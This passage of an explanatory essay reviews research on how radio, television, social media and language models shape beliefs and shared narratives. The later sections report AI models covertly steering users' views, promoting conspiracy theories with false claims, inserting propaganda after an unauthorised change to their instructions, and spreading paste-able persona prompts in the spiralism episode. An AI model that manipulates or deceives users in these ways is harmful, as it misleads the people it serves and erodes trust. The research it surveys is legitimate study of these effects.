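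Neither point shows that RTLM had no effect. Random errors in measuring who listened would usually hide a relationship, not create one. The prediction test is also demanding, because if coverage changes violence by 12% while other differences commonly make one village several times as violent as another, a model without the radio data can predict almost as well. Still, the test result is a good reason to be cautious about treating RTLM as the main cause.

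Straus reached a similar conclusion from interviews with perpetrators and from the timing and content of the broadcasts. His *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) rejects RTLM as a primary cause and argues that its effects depended on the violent situation around it. His 2019 restatement, under the same title, accepts that broadcasts set off some attacks, particularly near the capital. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) points out that an estimate of the station's average effect cannot disprove Straus's argument about the surrounding situation. Hills affected which villages could hear RTLM, but all the villages were in a country with a civil war and a government that wanted Tutsis dead.

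People also did much of the recruiting in person. The economist Thorsten Rogall, whose work is featured in the American Economic Association's *How did political elites in Rwanda get civilians to participate in genocide?*, stresses political leaders' role in drawing civilians into the killing. The evidence that RTLM helped start violence is now stronger than the evidence that it increased the total number of killers.

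### Government radio and ethnic identity after the genocide

The Tutsi-led rebels who ended the genocide formed a government that wanted people to think of themselves as Rwandans rather than Hutu or Tutsi. It rewrote school textbooks, required everyone to join monthly community work and made it illegal to mention ethnicity in public debate. People could go to prison for "genocide ideology", a very broadly defined crime. The government also used Radio Rwanda, which it now controlled, to promote the new identity.

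Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, asked whether the broadcasts changed how people saw each other. A research assistant coded more than 50 hours of radio and found that Radio Rwanda was over five times as likely as private stations to discuss national identity positively. The economists then studied 438 farmers in 52 villages in 2013 and 2014. Hills again weakened the signal in some villages, so they could compare the 48% of farmers who lived in villages with a good signal with the rest. The law and the textbooks applied throughout the country, so the study estimates the additional effect of radio.

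Researchers in Rwanda are not allowed to ask people whether they are Hutu or Tutsi. Blouin and Mukand instead asked about sources of income, including a state fund for survivors of the genocide. The law defines survivors as Tutsi, so anyone eligible for the fund was almost certainly Tutsi.

They measured the importance of ethnicity with what looked like a memory test. A farmer saw photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men while an interviewer read out a neutral remark about each, such as that he liked long walks. A few minutes later, she had to match the remarks to the faces. The measure was how often she confused men from the same ethnic group. When she gave a Tutsi man's remark to the wrong man, three of the seven men she could have chosen were Tutsi. Someone who paid no attention to ethnicity would therefore choose a man from the same group in about 3/7, or 43%, of her mistakes. Someone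 who had mentally sorted the men into Hutu and Tutsi would choose one much more often.

The farmers also chose task partners from among strangers at the same session and answered questions about trust. In a final game, each sender received 600 francs, about a day's wage, and could pass any amount to a stranger. The researchers matched the amount passed, and the stranger decided how much to return. Some senders played privately, while others knew that everyone would see their offer on a board.

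| Measure | Average without a good signal | Estimated difference with one |
|---|---|---|
| Memory mistakes that stayed within an ethnic group | 85.5% | 10 to 13 percentage points lower |
| Choices of partner from the other group, as a share of those possible | 42% | 16 to 17 points higher |
| Trust in "other communities", from 1 to 4 | 2.92 | About a quarter of a point higher |
| Private offers to someone from the other group | 325 francs | 149 to 169 francs higher |
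| Public offers to someone from the other group | 355 francs | No clear difference |

The memory test is the most convincing result, because people who didn't know what it measured could hardly have faked their answers. It also shows that radio did not stop people from sorting others by ethnicity. With a good signal, between 72% and 76% of mistakes stayed within an ethnic group, compared with the 43% expected from guessing. Relative to that baseline, the broadcasts removed between a fifth and a third of this tendency, which is a lot for a radio station.

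The trust game bears on whether Rwandans only pretend to get along. In villages without a good signal, people seemed to offer more to the other group when their offers were public, as they might if they feared disapproval. In villages with a good signal, public and private offers were similar. Blouin and Mukand infer that private attitudes had moved towards the behaviour the government demanded in public.

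This is their most interesting result but also one of the least certain. Only 92 people played the private game with someone from the other group. The usual margin of error around the lower estimate runs from about 45 to 250 francs. In the raw averages, people in villages with good reception offered less, and the difference reversed only after the researchers adjusted for village features such as distance from towns and transmitters. People who heard more government radio may also have been less willing to believe that a private offer would stay private.

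The survey answers are even weaker evidence, because nobody knows what each farmer understood by "community", and implausible definitions of good reception also produced large effects. The choice of partners held up better under these checks. Other stations showed no consistent pattern, and neither did an imaginary network of transmitters placed on ten mountains without real ones. The results were also broadly similar in villages that had received RTLM in 1994 and villages that had not.

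A weaker habit of sorting people by ethnicity is a change in identity, but not quite a shared narrative. A shared narrative would also require listeners to know that other people had come to think of themselves as Rwandans, which the study did not measure. An earlier experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) examined what people thought about others. She randomly assigned Rwandan communities to listen together for a year to a radio soap opera about either reconciliation or health. The reconciliation story changed what listeners thought was normal and how they behaved, but did little to change their personal beliefs. The change in what listeners thought was normal may be more important for an institution if it depends on what people expect of each other.

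Some Rwandan institutions also conflict with the new story, because they preserve the distinction that the state asks people to forget. Baldwin's *Constructing identity through commemoration* describes an annual mourning period in which officials and citizens discuss ethnicity openly, despite official silence during the rest of the year. The survivors' fund likewise gives money to people in a category that other policies discourage them from mentioning.

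Nobody knows how long the effects of the broadcasts last or whether a new government could reverse them. Blouin and Mukand also warn that attitudes may be much easier to change in an autocracy, where listeners have no critical station to turn to. Broadcasts can have unintended effects too. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues (2014) found that Croatian villages within reach of Serbian public radio, which was meant for listeners in Serbia, voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists.

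The American film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) also affected national identity, but less benignly than in the Rwandan case. It retold the Civil War as a tragedy for white people on both sides and made heroes of the Ku Klux Klan. Elena Esposito and colleagues (2023) found that screenings made public language more patriotic, increased enlistment in the army and brought the cultures of North and South closer together. The film helped to unite white Americans by presenting Black Americans as a common enemy. Desmond Ang (2023) found that lynchings and race riots rose sharply when the film arrived in a county.

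### Entertainment television in Italy

Television can affect politics even without political programming. In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, spread across Italy with films, cartoons, quizzes and soap operas. Some towns received it several years before others because of the terrain and where its transmitters happened to be. Berlusconi did not enter politics until 1994.

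Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei (2019) found that Silvio Berlusconi's party won almost one percentage point more of the vote in 1994 in towns that had received his Mediaset channels early. The difference lasted for five elections. It came mainly from people who had been very young or fairly old when the channels arrived, the groups that watched the most television. Those who had watched as children did worse as adults on reading and arithmetic tests and were less involved in civic life. Older viewers seem to have stayed loyal to the channels and later watched their news.

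Mediaset had commercial reasons to reach some towns first, and those towns might have favoured Berlusconi even without its broadcasts. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing places where the signal should have differed only because of terrain. The effect of one percentage point was small beside the 21% his party won nationally, but it was remarkably persistent. The channels apparently changed the skills and habits that viewers later brought to politics, without giving them a political story to believe.

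### Mobile internet and trust in government

Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary internet use. They combined coverage maps with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. As 3G reached a region, approval of the government fell, but only where the government did not censor the internet. Among these regions, the fall was larger where the government censored newspapers and television.

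Governments probably deserved to lose some of this trust. When the Panama Papers and other revelations exposed real corruption, people with 3G became more likely to think their government was corrupt. In Europe, a decade of 3G expansion reduced governing parties' vote share by an estimated four to five percentage points. Among opposition parties, only anti-establishment populists gained votes.

Telephone companies chose where to build these networks, so regions that got 3G early may also have been changing in other ways. As a check, the researchers used the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and slows construction. But lightning also varies by geography, which raises a milder version of Zhao's worry about distance from Wittenberg. The finding about censorship is more persuasive, because economic growth alone would not obviously reduce trust only where the internet was uncensored.

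### Facebook, Instagram and X

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on large experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. One showed some 23,000 Facebook users about a third less from people and pages on their own political side. Others showed users the newest posts first, or removed posts that friends had reshared. After three months, none of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation. In another experiment, researchers paid some users to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. These users knew less about the news, but their feelings about the parties barely changed.

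These results are strong evidence that adjusting someone's feed for a few months won't transform their politics, but weaker evidence about how social media affected the country. Most users had been on the platforms for years, so the experiments tested whether a short break undoes the effects of long exposure. Meta also changed its main algorithm during the study period to reduce the spread of unreliable news. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) argued that this made the ordinary feed, which served as the control, look better than usual.

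An experiment on the platform X supports the first of these objections. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative views on several issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back. Users had started following conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and they kept following them after it was off. Neither switch affected how warmly people felt about the two parties.

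People's feelings can also shift when researchers change what they see more precisely. During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to show about 1,250 users of X more or fewer posts that were hostile to the other party. Within ten days, the users' feelings towards that party's supporters had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers did not need X's permission, so other groups can repeat the work and choose what to test.

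All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people in a country where everyone else's stayed the same. A woman who leaves Facebook still has neighbours, politicians and journalists who use it, and she still has to guess what they think. If social media mainly change what people expect of each other, an experiment on individuals could miss most of the effect. Comparing whole regions, as the 3G study did, can capture that effect, but with less certainty about what caused it.

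### When the effects were large

| Case | Who controlled the channel | What changed | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| German radio until 1933 | Governments opposed to the Nazis | Votes | Reversed within five weeks of Hitler taking office |
| German radio from 1933 | The Nazis | Votes, party membership, denunciations | Into the dictatorship |
| Coughlin's broadcasts | A priest with many rivals on the air | Votes, support for the war | Beyond his last broadcast |
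| RTLM | Allies of the government | The start of violence; participation is disputed | The genocide lasted about 100 days |
| Radio Rwanda after the genocide | The government, with no critical rival | Ethnic identity and trust | Unknown |
| Italian television | Berlusconi | Votes, skills, civic habits | Five elections |
| Mobile internet | Many sources, unless governments censored them | Approval of governments, votes | Up to a decade of data |
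| Facebook and Instagram | Meta | Knowledge of the news, but hardly any attitudes | Tests of six weeks to three months |

Broadcasting tended to matter most when one side controlled what people could hear. The Nazis, RTLM and the Rwandan government after 1994 all broadcast with state backing to listeners who had few other sources. Mobile internet also fits this pattern, because it did the most damage to governments that had controlled the older media. American newspapers competed for readers and did little to change how those readers voted. Coughlin and Berlusconi are partial exceptions, since both influenced votes despite having competitors, but their effects were correspondingly modest.

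Messages were also more effective when they matched what listeners already believed. Nazi radio strengthened antisemitism in places with a history of it, and Coughlin had the most influence among his fellow Catholics. Radio Rwanda may be an exception, since it worked against a division that had led to genocide only two decades earlier. But many Rwandans had good reason to want that division to disappear, and those who publicly disagreed could be punished by law.

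Effects seem to have lasted longer when they became part of people's habits or organisations. German voters responded quickly to a change in the news. Italian children who grew up with commercial television carried its effects into adulthood, and users of X kept following the accounts that an algorithm had led them to. None of these studies followed the same people for long enough to show this pattern directly, so it is more a reasonable guess than a finding.

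Most of the evidence concerns votes and violence. Only the Rwandan studies and the one on *The Birth of a Nation* come close to measuring a shared identity, and hardly any studies examined whether a medium changed an institution's rules. Votes can put different people in charge of a parliament without changing how it works. Germany's institutions changed completely after 1933, but the Nazis gained control of the radio because Hitler was already chancellor. Rwanda's new government likewise took power by winning a war, and then used the radio to change what people thought of each other.

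## What language models do to beliefs, language and shared stories

Researchers could not randomly choose which Rwandan villages received RTLM's radio broadcasts, so they relied on differences in reception caused by hills. Language models are easier to study because an experimenter can randomly choose who talks to a model and what it argues for. Many such trials now show that a conversation with a model can change what someone believes. They provide less evidence about what happens when people use models as they please, or whether the new beliefs become shared.

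### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. Almost 77,000 British adults said how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and then answered again. The average conversation moved opinions 9.4 percentage points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

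The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. When researchers told the models to focus on facts and evidence, opinions moved by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

The most persuasive versions were also less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. Lying doesn't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since a model told to invent evidence was no more convincing. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, suspects a model pressed for more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

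Rand and other colleagues also tested models on voters during three national elections. Among likely Trump voters in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris raised her standing by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland the following year, models moved opposing voters by about ten points. Americans may have been harder to move because they had already heard a lot about both candidates. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported the candidate on the right. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them wary but also meant they had agreed to listen.

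Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with skilled human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance, but the models still beat them by 4.6 points. A model's typical reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The models' advantage apparently came from volume, as early printers' advantage over copyists did.

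Models can change what people do as well as what they think. In the same research, a model persuaded people to give Save the Children 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than canvassers did, but the difference was gone when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A related study of 14,779 British adults, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found sizeable effects on political behaviour, including signing real petitions. Signatures matter more to a shared narrative than private changes of mind because other people can count them.

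### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A language model then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and more than a quarter of participants in the first experiment stopped leaning towards it. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated almost every claim in a sample of the model's arguments true and none false.

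Conversations with a model reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people did not regard it as an impartial machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert, and found no significant difference between the groups. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed even though people know they are AI. Such conversations can also work while a story is still forming. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that they reduced belief in conspiracy theories within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk.

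The same method works in the other direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised their belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as effective. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the increase shrank to 4.6 points, but the decrease was still 11 points. GPT-5.2, a later model, usually refused to promote the theory and argued against it instead.

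These are the main results on how long the effects lasted and how accurate the models were:

| Trial | Participants | Immediate effect | What remained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in Britain | 9.4 points | 36–42% after a month, for GPT-4o | 81% of claims accurate |
| Voter trials | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | Up to 3.9 points in the US, about 10 elsewhere | About a third after a month in the US | Mostly accurate |
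| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 in Britain | 12.9 points among those re-surveyed | 1.9 points after 5–10 months | Varied widely between models |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | 2,190 in the US | 12–17 points | No detectable loss after two months | 99.2% of checked claims true |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | 3,996 in the US | 12–14 points either way, for GPT-4o without a truth instruction | The researchers corrected false claims immediately | 23–27% of claims false when promoting a theory |

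*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives the figure for how much of the American voters' shift remained. Shifts in political opinion faded much faster than doubts about conspiracy theories, perhaps because people keep hearing arguments about tax or immigration, while someone who has learned why the twin towers collapsed may not hear the opposing case again for months.

The trials partly support Mercier's view of human scepticism, since people changed their minds in response to evidence. But they were bad at noticing when the evidence was false. In the 2026 comparison with debaters, the proportion of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Conversations with an unrestricted model contained an average of 37 checkable claims in a quarter of an hour, and it is hard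 to stay vigilant about that many.

The last experiment by Costello and colleagues bears most directly on shared stories because it measured what people would say in public. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after talking to a model, and said how likely they were to share it. Private belief moved about as far whether the model argued for or against the theory. But the proportion willing to post in the theory's favour fell by 23.9 percentage points when the model argued against it, and rose by less than nine points when the model argued for it. That rise was not clearly distinguishable from zero.

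These were mock posts, so the participants risked nothing. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can make a story more believable without making people willing to repeat it, perhaps because they worry about looking foolish. Thousands of people could then come to half-believe the same rumour without knowing that others do too.

### From a trial to a population

A trial measures the effect of a conversation on people who have one. Suppose it moves them by 5 percentage points, but only one person in ten has such a conversation in ordinary life. The average effect across the population is then

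5 × 1/10 = 0.5 percentage points.

If only a third of that lasts until election day, about 0.17 points remain. Models that argue for opposing candidates could cancel out part of the remainder.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion when people choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for a month as they might use ChatGPT. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the ordinary version, some of whom had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

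The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. The researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money, and they added features that encouraged people to discuss economics. But 40% of people with the secretly persuasive version never saw it mention basic income.

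Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. On the broader measure, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. Being in the secret group raised the chance of getting at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. If those messages had been as effective as the open conversation, the group's average would have moved by 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 standard deviations, but it moved by 0.034. A brief argument in a conversation about something else was therefore roughly a fifth as effective as a conversation devoted to the subject. The one-in-ten calculation would give too high a figure if it counted such passing remarks as conversations.

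Participants in the secret group were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company could try to make the chatbot more persuasive, for example by training the model to persuade instead of just instructing it, but people might then be more likely to notice the bias. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a developer could quietly shift a population's views on one issue by changing a model's instructions. It did not test the effects of years of use, or of a slant in a model's answers on many subjects.

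Political conversations are rare but may still involve many people. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Someone who has ten conversations a week for eight weeks has 80 in total. If each has a 0.5% chance of concerning elections or voting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995⁸⁰, or about 33%. The real figure is probably lower, because people who care about politics will account for many of these conversations.

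Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in a British survey, about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. In their experiments, people who asked a model about political issues learned about as much as those who searched the internet. Models may therefore influence more voters by answering their questions than by campaigning.

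### Words, styles and ideas

People already write a great deal of public text with the help of language models. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects estimates that people used them on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and for about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late that year. Medical researchers suddenly began to write "delve" and "crucial" much more often. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) notes that these increases were sharper than those in pandemic-related words.

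When "delve" appears in a scientist's abstract, a language model may have put it there, so the abstract doesn't show whether the scientist uses the word herself. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues therefore studied speech. For *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), they collected 1.4 million podcast episodes and picked out spontaneous conversation. Liapis and Panagopoulos report that the study found words that models favour became more common in unscripted speech after ChatGPT's release. Fashions in speech can change for many reasons, but the researchers also found that people picked up a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure to them, which makes it more likely that models contributed to the change.

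AI writing suggestions can affect more than vocabulary. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indian participants towards Western ways of writing. An Indian participant who typed "S" for the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan might see a suggestion for the American basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. Rejecting it took extra work that an American participant did not have to do.

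Groups also produce fewer distinct ideas when their members all consult a model. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), writers who received story ideas from a model wrote stories that readers judged more creative but that were more like one another. Lennart Meincke and colleagues found the same problem in 2025 in ideas for a toy made from a brick and a fan. Nine people who had used ChatGPT separately all called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The name may have been a good choice for any one of them, and the harm appears only when someone compares the results.

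Most of these experiments lasted for one session, so they don't show that a whole culture is becoming more uniform. Vanmassenhove suggests that the effect might accumulate because models favour common forms over rare ones, people publish the results, and developers train new models on them. In experiments with translation software that she describes, the French word for several female presidents, *présidentes*, disappeared. She also points out that printing standardised spelling and favoured dominant dialects. But a model, unlike a printer, can influence writers before they have decided what to say.

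### How states' media reach the models

A model's answers can favour a government even if nobody at the company wants them to, because developers train models on whatever text is plentiful. In 2025 Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues looked for China's state-coordinated media in a large public collection of training text. They found it throughout the Chinese-language part, especially in documents that mentioned political leaders. When they gave a small model extra training on such material, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government than those of models trained on other Chinese text.

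When the researchers also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English, the Chinese answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. In a comparison across countries, models were more favourable to governments in the local language where the press was less free. These differences could have other causes, since people who write in Chinese may hold different views from those who write in English. The extra-training experiment is stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the text themselves. A government can apparently influence AI without intending to, by filling the public record with its own version of events and keeping other versions out.

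Evidence that foreign propagandists can do this deliberately is weaker. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles that few people read, perhaps in the hope that models will absorb them. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. Chatbots cited the network mostly when better sources had little information on the question. The tests used different questions, and NewsGuard's concentrated on claims the network had already spread.

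Governments can also give developers orders. Since 2023 China has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu have found that Chinese models refuse political questions about China far more often than American ones. Owners have similar power. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed almost at once because the remarks were out of place. A consistent slant in answers to political questions would be harder to notice, especially for someone who reads only one language.

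### Conventions and stories that machines start

Groups of models can settle on a convention without anyone choosing it. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired models at random and asked each to pick a name from a list. Both gained points if they chose the same name and lost points if they did not. Each model had a record of only its own last few rounds and was not told it belonged to a larger group. The groups nevertheless settled on a single name. They often favoured particular names even when individual models had shown no preference at the start, and a minority that kept using a different name could sometimes switch the whole group to it.

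The models developed the convention, but people supplied the game, the list and the reason to agree. The experiment shows that agents can coordinate through repeated dealings with one another, as Menger thought traders did in arriving at a currency. It doesn't show that they would look for something to coordinate on if left alone.

Moltbook seemed to show this. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened this social network for AI agents in January 2026, and humans were supposedly only there to watch. Within days, agents were discussing their consciousness and posting scripture for a religion called Crustafarianism. The religion was a joke on the lobster theme of OpenClaw, the software many of the agents ran on. One tenet was that memory is sacred, a relevant concern for agents that forget most of a conversation when it ends. A user said his agent had founded the religion while he slept.

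People had more to do with Moltbook than the early reports suggested. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million registered agents, and that a human could easily post as an agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a regular schedule, so the agent posts at fairly even intervals unless its owner intervenes. Li measured the irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3.

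None of the six viral episodes Li examined came from a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts with irregular, human-like timing, one was mixed, and two came from accounts that had posted too little to judge. Timing is indirect evidence of autonomy, and an agent that posts on schedule may still be following its owner's instructions to be a prophet. There is also little sign that Crustafarianism had a community of followers, although it had scripture. David Holtz found that more than 90% of comments on the site received no reply, and that about a third of messages were exact copies of popular templates.

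Language models can drift towards religious language without being prompted to. When Anthropic left two copies of Claude Opus 4 to talk to each other in 2025, their conversations usually turned to consciousness, gratitude and spiritual unity. This tendency presumably came from their training, so people contributed to it indirectly.

Stories from models have had more effect when people adopted them. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, let two copies of Claude talk without supervision, and they produced a mock religion based on an obscene internet picture. Ayrey trained another model, Truth Terminal, partly on this material and supervised its posts on X. An anonymous person then created a cryptocurrency based on the joke, Truth Terminal promoted it, and the coins were briefly worth about a billion dollars in total. As with a banknote, buyers only had to expect that somebody else would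 want the coin, whether or not they believed in the religion.

This is probably the best example so far of Harari's fear that machines will write the stories behind money. It is a modest example because people arranged the conversations, trained the model, made the coin and traded it. Speculators have also bought plenty of coins based on jokes that humans wrote.

In the spring of 2025, some people who had long conversations with ChatGPT began to believe they had awakened a conscious being. Adele Lopez describes in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) how they posted the chatbot's messages on Reddit and Discord. The messages were full of spirals and recursion, and some included instructions that other people could paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar character. Journalists began to call the movement spiralism. Lopez found that most cases involved GPT-4o, and that many started after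 OpenAI made it better at remembering earlier conversations.

No one had told the model to found a movement, and the same themes appeared in its conversations with users who apparently did not know each other. But users did encourage it, sometimes for weeks, and they decided what to publish. Nobody has a reliable count of the members, and Lopez collected cases that were visible online, so her account can show what happened to some users but not how often it happens. These groups nevertheless come closer to having a shared narrative than anything on Moltbook, because their members know that others hold the same beliefs, and some have acted on those beliefs by copying the texts and recruiting.

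### Private answers and common knowledge

People use models for advice much more than for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which covered 48 countries, 7% of people and 15% of those under 25 said they used a chatbot for news each week. By July 2025 about 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to a study by OpenAI and academic economists. Nearly 30% of their messages were requests for practical guidance, such as on learning or staying healthy, while about 2% concerned relationships or personal reflection. Use for company looks more common when people are counted instead of messages. In a UK AI Security Institute survey published in 2025, a third of British adults had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous twelve months, and 8% did so weekly. All these numbers have probably grown.

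Whether two people are told the same thing matters much more for news than for advice about a leaking boiler, because a news reader may want to know what everyone else has heard as well as what happened. Anderson's newspaper reader was sure that thousands of strangers were reading the same thing that morning. Someone who asks a chatbot about a news event gets an answer written for her, and she can't tell whether her neighbour asked about it, what he asked or what he was told.

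However, a few companies supply most of the answers, and their models resemble one another. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". If political answers are as similar, people who consult competing models could end up with more in common than people who read rival newspapers. Nobody has shown that political answers are this similar, and the differences between Chinese and English answers suggest that only people who use the same language may share a common source.

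Getting the same answer from a chatbot would not be enough for people to act together, because each person also has to expect the others to act. In the town described earlier, a resident will join the protest against the mayor only if she thinks there is more than a 1/4 chance that enough others will come. Suppose everyone has privately asked a chatbot about him and learned that he took bribes, but she doesn't know that the others have. She puts the chance that enough people asked at 0.5, the chance that they got the same answer at 0.6, and the chance that they would then risk coming at 0.4. Multiplying these gives 0.12, which is below 1/4, so she stays at home.

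If the chatbot instead answered in a public forum that most residents read, its answer would work like the loudspeaker on market day, which raised her estimate to 0.54, and she would go.

Some people already use models this way in public. On X, a user can tag Grok beneath a post and ask whether it is true, and everyone who reads the thread can see the reply. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and Rand counted more than a million such requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, over about seven months in 2025. A reply in a busy thread can create common knowledge among its readers, though this may be only the knowledge that they disagree about whether to trust the reply.

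The human groups that formed around chatbot text are further evidence for this. Spiralists received their messages in private but became a movement by posting them on a forum, and Truth Terminal's followers all read the same public account on a social network. In both cases, people shared the text through older media.

No one yet knows whether private answers from language models are weakening common knowledge across a whole society. The persuasion trials measured what participants believed, but not what they thought other people had heard. Paluck's experiment with a Rwandan soap opera suggests that this omission is serious, since listeners' sense of what was normal changed most. A trial could give one group private answers about a local dispute, show another group the same answers on a public page, and then ask everyone what they expect their neighbours to do.

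## What language models do to courts, offices, churches and other institutions

The persuasion trials measured private beliefs, but a court or a tax office can enforce its decisions on people whatever they believe. Two papers predict that AI will greatly harm institutions.

### Hartzog and Silbey on what AI does to an institution's staff

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Boston University law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. They say these institutions last because the people in them pass on skills, argue about the rules and learn to work with each other, which lets the institutions adapt without losing the public's trust. They argue that the way developers design AI encourages people to stop doing these things.

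AI weakens an institution's expertise even when it is right, because staff get less practice and have less to teach their successors. When it is wrong, somebody has to find and fix the mistake. Decisions also suffer, because software makes choices that officials used to argue about. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who gets a $100,000 bill from an office that cannot explain how its AI reached the figure. He can't contest reasons that nobody knows, and other taxpayers can't tell whether the same thing will happen to them. They also think AI isolates people, because workers who consult a machine have fewer reasons to deal with colleagues who disagree with them.

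The tax example is a good argument against unexplained decisions, but a legislature could require the tax office to give reasons. The claim that AI "can only look backwards" has become less plausible since a model found the new 3-SAT algorithm.

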